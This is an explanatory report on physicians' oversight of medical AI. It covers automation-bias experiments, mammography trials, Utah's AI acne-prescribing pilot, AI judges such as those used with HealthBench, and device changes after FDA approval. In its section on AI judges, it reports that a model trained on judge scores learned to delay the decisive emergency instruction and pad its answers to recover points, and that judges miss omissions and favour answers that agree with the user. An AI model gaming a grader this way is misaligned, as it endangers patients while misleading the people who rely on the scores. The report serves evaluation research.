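An explanation of this kind can highlight the right part of the image even when the diagnosis is wrong. If the model mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia, a highlighted patch of lung looks reasonable for either diagnosis. Explanations also seem to add little when the AI is mostly right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when an explanation was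 added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects radiologists from being misled by AI errors. In the experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

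| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong category more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But a wrong category doesn't always mean a missed cancer, and the answers didn't affect any patient's care.

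Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. The study had too few readers to show that experts are immune to automation bias.

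### Faulty advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

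NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT. Three reviewers, who did not know which group each physician was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

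Those averages include the three cases for which both groups received good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the faulty cases was about 28 points. Some of that loss comes from not having good advice rather than from following bad advice, but the trial can't show how much because it had no group working without AI. The course didn't prevent the problem, but it may have reduced it; the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison.

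More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help staff answer patients' messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a second 2025 study, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients in a simulation. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccines, and one overlooked symptoms that could have meant a blood clot and needed urgent care. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

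At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one physician caught all four errors. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. The study's report mentions no comparison group that wrote replies from scratch, so it's unclear how many physicians would have missed the blood clot without an AI draft.

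In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied errors that a model made by itself. Their assistant, CORA, searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then read CORA's answers and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

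Physicians' accuracy across 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. This benefit is considerable, and it helps balance the findings of experiments that deliberately make a third or half of the advice wrong.

When physicians were right and CORA was wrong, the physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 decisions where no citation seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so this doesn't prove that the citations caused the difference. An error that a textbook passage appears to support is probably more plausible to begin with, and a physician who already finds the answer convincing may judge its sources generously.

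### Which errors physicians catch

Physicians are best at catching an AI error when they can see evidence that contradicts it. They may notice that the AI's answer doesn't match a source, or an experienced radiologist may recognise a marked blood vessel as a normal variation. If the chest-scan model marked a rib as a tumour, most radiologists would probably dismiss the mark in seconds.

A plausible error is harder to catch because checking it can require as much work as making the diagnosis. The outdated vaccination advice in the message study read like current advice. A physician could catch it only by remembering the new guidance or looking it up, and nothing in the draft suggested that it needed checking.

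AI omissions are even harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen to question. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The absence of a mark seems to have reassured them. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study was small and its cases contained an unusually high number of AI errors.

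In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave language models the records of real and published cases one stage at a time and asked for a decision at each stage. In cardiology admissions at a Chinese hospital, the models failed mostly by omitting urgent actions and settling on a diagnosis too early. Among the runs that ended with an acceptable diagnosis, 55% included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm, which a physician checking only the final diagnosis would have missed.

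Physicians can also miss errors that are plainly visible, as most did with the misspelled drug name. The researchers suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. This is a problem for developers, since making a model more reliable may make its remaining errors harder to catch.

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. But a model's mistake can reach more physicians than a colleague's, because the model can repeat it in every hospital that uses it.

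### Patterns spread over many patients

A physician who examines every case carefully may still miss a systematic error. Suppose a model wrongly suggests pneumonia for 15% of patients over 80 and 5% of younger ones. A physician who sees 20 patients over 80 in a month would get about three false suggestions, rather than the one expected at the younger patients' rate. All three patients might have a cough and a cloudy X-ray, so even a physician who rejected all three suggestions would have little reason to suspect a pattern.

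Clinicians sometimes cannot detect an error from an individual decision. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past health spending to estimate how ill people were. Because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected too few Black patients. In the researchers' simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the bias using data on 49,618 patients, whereas a physician would have seen only that a particular patient had not been selected.

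Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that experience with a model doesn't necessarily reveal the pattern either. They asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with a new drug for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive, but in both groups 70% recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw the outcome immediately after each decision, which seldom happens in practice.

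The table gives the results for the 105 physicians in the analysis. The expected recoveries follow from the share of patients treated and the two recovery rates. The correct answer on the physicians' rating scale for the drug was 50 for both groups.

| AI's label | Share treated | Expected recoveries among 30 patients | Average rating of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 89% | 19 | 69.5 |
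| Less sensitive | 56% | 14 | 51 |

The physicians trusted the labels, so they treated fewer of the "less sensitive" patients. As a result, fewer of those patients recovered, which appeared to confirm the labels. To discover the error, a physician would have had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only. In a second experiment, the drug helped no one, and the physicians failed to notice that as well.

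In practice, physicians know more about their patients than a label provides, which should make some false classifications easier to spot. But they wait weeks for outcomes and often never learn them. Detecting a pattern of false classifications requires records from many patients, which a hospital can collect by validating the model locally or sampling its outputs for later review.

### The MASAI trial

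The best evidence in favour of physicians working with AI comes from breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual practice, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

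According to Sánchez's summary of the trial's earlier results, radiologists with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual practice, and needed 44% fewer readings. A higher detection rate alone could be misleading, because some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal result or within two years of the last screening.

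Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results.

| Result | With AI support | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without, but the difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University announced the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%, and it did show this. The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers were harmless.

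Large screening programmes outside the trial have reported similar gains. In Germany, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That comparison was not randomized, so the two groups of women may have differed.

These results don't contradict the experiments with planted errors. The Swedish radiologists met AI errors at their natural frequency, could inspect each marked area and had a second reader for the riskiest scans. Some of them may well have accepted wrong output, but the programme as a whole still detected more cancers, without more false alarms and with much less reading.

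MASAI's result applies to the workflow and software version it tested, Transpara 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. This looks like an improvement, but changing versions could also change which mammograms get two readers.

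### Testing the physician and the model together

A trial like MASAI measures how many tumours radiologists find when they work with a model, which neither a test of the model nor a test of the physician's check can measure. Suppose radiologists working alone find 800 of 1,000 tumours, and the chest-scan model marks 900. The number they find together depends on how often the radiologists accept a correct mark and how many of the 100 unmarked tumours they find themselves. For the unmarked tumours, the table uses the 71% and 39% from the eye-tracking study. The acceptance rates are made up.

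| Correct marks accepted | Unmarked tumours found | Total found |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 71 of 100 | 926 |
| 95% | 39 of 100 | 894 |
| 80% | 39 of 100 | 759 |

The same model could therefore help the radiologists or leave them worse off than they were alone. Its sensitivity in a laboratory test would be 90% in all three cases. An experiment with planted errors could show how the radiologists respond when the model misses a tumour, but not how often it misses one in practice.

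Physicians do reject correct AI output. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from 45,602 women at two NHS centres to test what would happen if Google's AI replaced the second reader. Pairs of readers settled disagreements, and at one centre they reviewed every decision to recall a woman for further tests. This review raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, which would have spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall.

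But the readers also overruled the AI for 93 women whom it had correctly recalled. Most of these cancers were found only later, between screenings or at the next round three years on, so recalling the women could have caught them earlier. Some of the readers' decisions were understandable, because the AI had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 women whose cancer had a recorded location. After the review, screening with the AI was about as accurate as screening with two human readers, and the reading took an estimated 40% less time.

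Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice when making diagnoses. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A hospital that knew only the model's score would have expected a much larger improvement. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little.

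The results of even a trial that tests the physician and model together can go out of date, because using AI may change the physician. At four Polish endoscopy centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they performed without AI in the three months before AI came into routine use. In the three months after, the rate for colonoscopies without AI was 22.4%. Sánchez cautions that the patients or other circumstances may also have changed. If AI use did cause the decline, physicians may become less able to check the AI the longer they use it.

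### Attempts to improve the check

One common proposal is to have physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 clinicians. According to the summary of the trial in *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but clinicians and the AI together did not do clearly better than the AI alone.

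Delaying the AI's answer is not enough to stop physicians from accepting its errors. The physicians in Chanda's study had all recorded their own answers first, and they still gave up correct ones in 15 of 23 decisions when a citation seemed to support the AI's error. Recording answers first does let a hospital count how often the AI changes a physician's unaided opinion for better or worse.

Showing physicians a model's written reasoning has had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared several explanation formats in an experiment with 101 physicians on radiology cases. Step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made physicians more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*. In a study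 of rare blood diseases, however, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not undo the effect of its biased answers (*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*). Perhaps step-by-step reasoning helps when it contains a flaw that physicians can spot, but not when a smooth argument supports the wrong answer.

A warning attached to each answer looks more promising. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a numerical rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others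 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, and such errors may be fairly easy for three independent models to detect. If all the models had learned the same outdated treatment from the same journals, the light could be green for a wrong answer.

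Software can also withhold the AI's advice in some cases, which *From model failure to system harm* (2026) lists as a way to reduce automation bias. The paper adds that having a clinician present is not enough unless they have the knowledge, mental space and authority to intervene. A physician with two minutes per patient may notice something odd but have no time to pursue it.

Physicians who catch an error may ask the AI to fix it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 150 errors. Telling the AI only to reconsider resolved 24.8% of them, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But the AI made new, potentially unsafe decisions after 30.2% of the detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the simple requests to reconsider, so the physician would have to check the revised plan too.

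## Physician review in bulk: Utah's prescribing pilot and answer grading

Having a physician check every answer uses up much of the time AI is supposed to save. Physicians can instead check the first few hundred cases closely and only a sample after that. Utah is trying this with an AI that prescribes acne treatments. Developers of medical chatbots similarly have physicians grade a batch of answers before releasing a new version.

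### The acne pilot

The start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot on October 5, 2026. Adults with mild or moderate acne pay $4.99 a month, enter basic health information and upload photographs of their face, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The AI chooses from a list of preapproved topical treatments. Patients who need other drugs, or who don't improve, go to one of Nolla's clinicians.

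*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages of decreasing physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. In the second stage, the AI issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards each day. In the third, a physician checks a weekly sample. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), the second stage ends with the 500th patient, but Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it would cover about 500 patients after the first 100.

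Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but the state relaxed its rules for Nolla through a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The contract expressly does not endorse or approve the technology. Nolla must follow the safety protocol in its own proposal, and all parties must sign any change to it. The company's terms of service may not disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI's output. Nolla may share de-identified patient data with outside auditors whom the office has vetted. The state can extend such a pilot twice, by 12 months each time, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*.

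Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

### What a run of good cases proves

If the AI makes an error in a fraction p of its prescriptions, and each case is independent, the chance that n prescriptions contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, a statistician sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

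p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 100 prescriptions contain no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3%, with 95% confidence. For 500 prescriptions, it is about 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower, but if Nolla went on to treat 10,000 people, a 3% error rate would mean 300 wrong prescriptions and a 0.6% rate would mean 60.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer notices every error. In the study of AI-drafted replies to patients, at most 35% of physicians caught any given planted error. The table shows how the limits rise if reviewers in Utah miss some errors.

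| Prescriptions reviewed, no errors found | Reviewer notices all errors | Reviewer notices half | Reviewer notices 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Acne is probably easier to review than a patient's message about chest pain, and Nolla's short list of treatments leaves less room for mistakes. Automation bias could still affect a physician who has approved 90 prescriptions in a row. The physician also works largely from what the patient submitted, so if a patient didn't mention that she was pregnant, the AI and the physician could make the same mistake. Nolla's weekly check-ins with patients may reveal some errors that a review of prescriptions can't.

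Early results also apply to later patients only if the later patients resemble the early ones. If a group with a particular skin tone makes up 10% of patients, the first 100 patients include about 10 from that group, and the first 500 about 50. A perfect record in those 10 is compatible with an error rate of 26% for the group, and a perfect record in those 50 with a rate of almost 6%.

The third assumption is that the AI stays the same. If Nolla retrained it after the 400th patient, only the last 100 cases would be direct evidence about the new version, and the limit would go back up to 3%. The earlier cases would still be some evidence if the change was small, but finding out how much would require testing the new version on them. This is a simple form of Coleman's objection about adaptive systems.

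If the physician approved all of the first 100 prescriptions unchanged, that might even be a bad sign. Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of 100 approvals in a row is under 2%. Such a result could mean that the pilot's patients were easier to treat or that the physician wasn't reviewing carefully. A disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the AI made an error, though, since two dermatologists may reasonably prefer different creams.

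For acne creams, these limits seem acceptable. Most errors would irritate a patient's skin or waste a few weeks, and Fadul says the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. The same plan would be much harder to defend for a drug that could kill one patient in 200. Fadul hopes to extend the programme to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in treating urinary tract infections and influenza. The adult acne cases would provide only weak evidence of how well the programme would work for teenagers, and almost none for the infections.

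### What the weekly sample can detect

In the third stage, the sample size determines how quickly a physician is likely to see a problem. The table gives the number of weeks needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one error, assuming the reviewer would notice it. The sample sizes are illustrative.

| True error rate | 10 cases a week | 20 cases a week | 50 cases a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 weeks | 3 weeks | 2 weeks |
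| 2% | 15 weeks | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 0.5% | 60 weeks | 30 weeks | 12 weeks |

With 10 cases a week, an error rate of 0.5% could easily go unseen for the whole pilot.

One error also doesn't show that the AI has got worse. If the error rate is normally 1% and the physician checks 20 cases a week, two errors in ten weeks would be typical. The company might investigate if it found five or more, which would happen by chance in about 5% of ten-week periods. But if the rate tripled to 3%, this rule would miss the change 28% of the time. At 200 prescriptions a week, the AI would have made about 60 errors over those ten weeks instead of 20.

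The sample is much better at catching sudden, large failures. If an update caused the AI to prescribe wrongly in a third of cases, a physician checking 20 would almost certainly notice in the first week. Nolla could catch more of the smaller problems by adding a targeted sample, for example of patients whose acne got worse, but it would have to analyse those cases separately because their error rate would be higher than average.

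Utah's earlier pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, has a stricter plan. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and then review a random sample of about 10%. If all 250 are correct, the error rate for that class is probably no higher than about 1.2%. Counting each class separately prevents good results for one from hiding bad results for another. Unlike a fixed sample, the 10% sample also grows with the number of patients.

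This plan did not satisfy the state's medical licensing board. In an April 2026 letter, the board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state included board members when it developed Nolla's pilot.

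Nolla also sends the state a monthly report. Zach Boyd, the director of the AI policy office, told KSL that it covers things like the number of patients served and the outcomes observed. Such a report would be more informative if it also gave the number of cases reviewed, because a finding of no errors means little without that number.

### HealthBench and the cost of grading

A physician reviewing a Nolla prescription considers only a short list of treatments. Physicians grading a chatbot's answers need a more elaborate method, because a chatbot can word an answer in many different ways.

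HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known attempt to provide one. It contains 5,000 health conversations between users and a chatbot. The company recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and they wrote 48,562 different criteria for judging the chatbot's next answer. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. If a user's neighbour has collapsed, an answer might earn points for advising the user to call the emergency services and lose points for suggesting they wait until morning. The score is the total earned divided by the maximum possible.

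The physicians wrote the criteria, but an AI model, GPT-4.1, grades each answer against them. OpenAI compared the model's grades with physicians' on 34 criteria that several physicians had agreed were important. Agreement was measured with macro F1, which averages a score for "met" and a score for "not met", so a grader can't do well by always choosing the more common grade. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 out of 1. In five of seven subject areas, it agreed with physicians more closely than the average physician did, which shows that physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion, even when they had agreed that the criterion was important.

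A model does the grading because the work would take physicians too long. Each conversation has about 10 criteria. If a physician spent 30 seconds on each criterion, grading one new version of a chatbot would take about 405 hours. Having three physicians grade every answer, so that a majority could settle disagreements, would take about 1,210 hours. A developer that released a new version every month would then need seven physicians working full time.

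A smaller sample is often enough to measure a chatbot's average quality. If physicians judged 400 answers acceptable or not, and 80% were acceptable, they would know the true share to within 4 percentage points. Using HealthBench's criteria, one physician could grade those answers in about 32 hours. Grading by hand is much less practical for finding rare and dangerous mistakes. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, a physician would have to read about 3,000 answers, which would take some 240 hours.

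### Training a model to grade like a physician

Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested whether AI could take over more of this work. They assembled GRAND-ROUNDS, a collection of 9,217 scores that physicians had given to answers in seven published studies. The answers came from 160 clinicians and nine AI models, but only 11 physicians scored them.

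The team measured agreement in two ways. The simpler is the share of answers on which two graders agree, but it can be misleading when most answers are good. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such graders who agreed on 90% of answers would have a kappa of (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Buckley and colleagues used a weighted version, which penalizes a four-point disagreement far more than a one-point disagreement.

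The researchers first gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 the published scoring rules but no further training. They then trained their own judge, PrecepTron, from an open model with 32 billion parameters, using between 2 and 46 scored cases per task. A small number of examples can be enough because the training method, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original parameters fixed and learns a much smaller set of adjustments. The table shows the share of answers on which each judge agreed with physicians.

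| Task | Physicians with each other | Best of the three large models | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published diagnostic cases (*New England Journal of Medicine*) | 92% | 87% (GPT-5) | 92% |
| Reasoning about teaching cases | 77% | 82% (Claude) | 77% or more |
| Real emergency department patients | 88% | 91% (Claude) | 88% or more |
| Diagnostic cases with a 19-point scale | 67% | 68% (Gemini) | 61% |
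| Decisions about treatment | 95% | 84% (Claude) | Below 95% |

Physicians agreed least on the longest scale, which gave them more ways to differ. They also disagree for other reasons. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI's warnings mattered. When physicians disagree like this, an AI judge can match only some of them.

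The large models were far less consistent than their best results suggest. On the 19-point scale, Gemini agreed with physicians on 68% of answers, but GPT-5 agreed on only 30% and Claude on 28%. Claude's scores averaged 71% for the published cases, compared with the physicians' 88%, but 82% for the emergency patients, compared with the physicians' 78%. A hospital that had checked Claude on the published cases and raised its scores to compensate would have made its scores for emergency patients even more inflated. A model used as a judge therefore needs a separate check for each task.

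PrecepTron runs on a single powerful graphics processor, so a hospital can grade answers about its own patients without sending their records elsewhere. It also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new grading by physicians. But its training teaches it to copy a particular panel, including the panel's faults. On the emergency cases, its kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 after training, although it agreed with physicians more often.

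The team also found a problem with the scoring rules. When GPT-5 was given no more than the first 50 tokens of a published case, about 40 words, it was credited with solving 42% of the cases if the right diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, and 12% if only its first choice counted. Buckley and colleagues suspect that some rules give credit for good guesses rather than sound reasoning. A judge that applies such rules exactly as physicians do will also give credit for the guesses.

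### What AI judges miss

Replacing an expert panel with one open-weight AI judge changed which of two clinical texts was judged better in 41.7% of comparisons. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite this figure, which appears to come from *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, by Pakull and colleagues (2026) in npj Digital Medicine. If there were no ties, a coin toss would have changed the winner in half. Some pairs may have been nearly equal in quality, in which case a different winner does little harm, and another judge might do better. Still, a developer who used this judge to choose between two versions of a product would often have chosen the version the experts thought worse.

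AI judges have known biases toward longer answers, answers in a particular position, answers that agree with the user and answers from their own family of models. Buckley and colleagues checked four of their tasks for a preference for the judge's own model family and found no systematic one, so this bias may depend on the task or the judge.

Omissions are a more serious weakness for medical use. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that the eight judge designs they describe could hardly distinguish a complete clinical note from the same note with a fact removed, though they were good at detecting added or altered facts. A note that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns could therefore get a passing score. Telling the judge to check for completeness didn't solve the problem. Performance partly recovered only when the judge compared each fact in the transcript with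 the note.

Overall agreement can hide such failures. If 5 of 100 notes are unsafe and a judge passes all 100, it agrees with physicians 95% of the time but finds none of the unsafe notes. Similarly, in an evaluation of AI advice on children's health, the judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale, but when asked for a pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

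Small changes to a judge's instructions can matter as much as the choice of judge. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, the judge confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors in their notes, and 79.0% after it was given a new instruction. Adding more judges may not help, because models from different companies can make the same errors. In the study of children's health, panels of models came no closer to the physicians' judgments than the best single model did.

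The risk grows when developers use a judge's scores to improve a product. If a team tries 50 versions of a scribe's instructions and keeps the one with the highest score, it may select a version that makes errors the judge doesn't detect. Training a model on the scores can have the same effect. In one study of medical consultations, a model trained this way learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and to make up the lost points with additional advice. It scored lower than the same model without this training on physicians' criteria that the developers had kept out of training.

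Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend testing each such change on cases not used in development, with assessors who don't know which version they are grading or how the judge rated it. They accept a lighter test for small, low-risk changes. The full test seems right for a change that could harm many patients, but it takes up much of the physician time that the judge was supposed to save. Current practice often falls short of even the lighter test. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used AI judges, 13 had no human experts check the results, and the rest used a median of three. The FDA is also interested in clinician review, and in a 2026 discussion paper it asked how developers should evaluate an AI that supervises another.

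A cheaper safeguard is to have physicians read a random sample of the answers that the judge passed, without telling them the verdict. Reading only the answers that the judge flagged or marked as uncertain would never reveal the errors it doesn't detect. If physicians read 300 passed answers and found none unsafe, up to 1% of all passed answers could still be unsafe, by the same calculation as for Nolla's patients. For a scribe that drafts a million notes a week, that could mean nearly 10,000 unsafe notes each week.

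## The FDA and devices that change after approval

A physician who grades a chatbot's answers evaluates the version in use that day. Nolla's acne prescriber, a hospital's AI scribe and the chest-scan model can also change after they are evaluated, and findings about the old version may not apply to the new one.

### Four kinds of change

The most familiar change is an update, in which the vendor retrains the chest-scan model on more scans, tests it and sends hospitals the new version. Because the update happens at a known time, a tester can run the old and new versions on the same scans and compare the results.

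An adaptive model uses continuous learning, which means it can keep changing after it is installed. Two hospitals that installed the same model in January could have different ones by June. As of November 2024, the FDA had approved no device that used continuous learning, according to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's directorate of health.

A product can also change when its developer does nothing. Many chatbots run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company maintains and can alter without notice. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI products through FDA review, advises developers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to hear about changes in advance. Innolitics also proposed in 2024 that developers rerun a standard test every night. Such a test can reveal a change well before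 it shows whether the change matters. If a chatbot normally gives the same answer as the night before to 195 of 200 questions, and one night does so for only 150, someone has probably altered the model. Physicians would then have to read the changed answers to find out whether they are worse.

Finally, patients or medical practice can change while the model stays the same, as when COVID-19 led Michigan to pause its sepsis alerts. The table shows how each change affects earlier evidence.

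| Change | Earlier certificate | Earlier data review | Earlier physician assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's update | Describes the old version | Omits any new training data | Grades apply to the old version's answers |
| Continuous learning | Describes the starting point only | Never complete, because new patients keep becoming training data | Goes out of date gradually, with no signal to repeat it |
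| Unannounced foundation-model change | May be out of date without anyone knowing | Was probably incomplete anyway | Goes out of date without anyone knowing |
| New patients or practice | Still describes the software, but perhaps not its accuracy | Still describes the data, but the patients may no longer resemble them | Past grades may not apply to the new cases |

A physician who checks each output at least sees the new version's answers, but experience with the old version can mislead them. A radiologist who has learned that the chest-scan model often marks blood vessels by mistake may dismiss a real tumour that the updated model marks.

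### When testing takes longer than updating

Suppose the developer of the chest-scan model releases a new version every quarter. An outside laboratory starts testing each version on the day of its release and needs six months to finish.

| Version | In use | Certificate issued |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January to March | End of June |
| 2 | April to June | End of September |
| 3 | July to September | End of December |

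If a developer releases a new version every three months and each test takes six months, every certificate arrives three months after hospitals have stopped using the version it describes. If the test took six weeks, the version in use would have a certificate about half the time. The developer could instead hold back each version until its test was finished, which is roughly what European rules require for significant changes. With a six-month test, patients would then get every improvement six months late, including corrections of known faults.

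However, a laboratory would spend most of the six months finding scans and having radiologists label them. Once it has a labelled collection, testing the next version on it might take a day. Coleman's objection that a certificate expires with the next update is therefore much weaker against a laboratory that keeps its scans and retests every version. The laboratory would have to keep the scans secret and replace some regularly, so that developers don't tune their updates to them. It would also need recent scans to detect a change in patients.

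### Changes approved in advance

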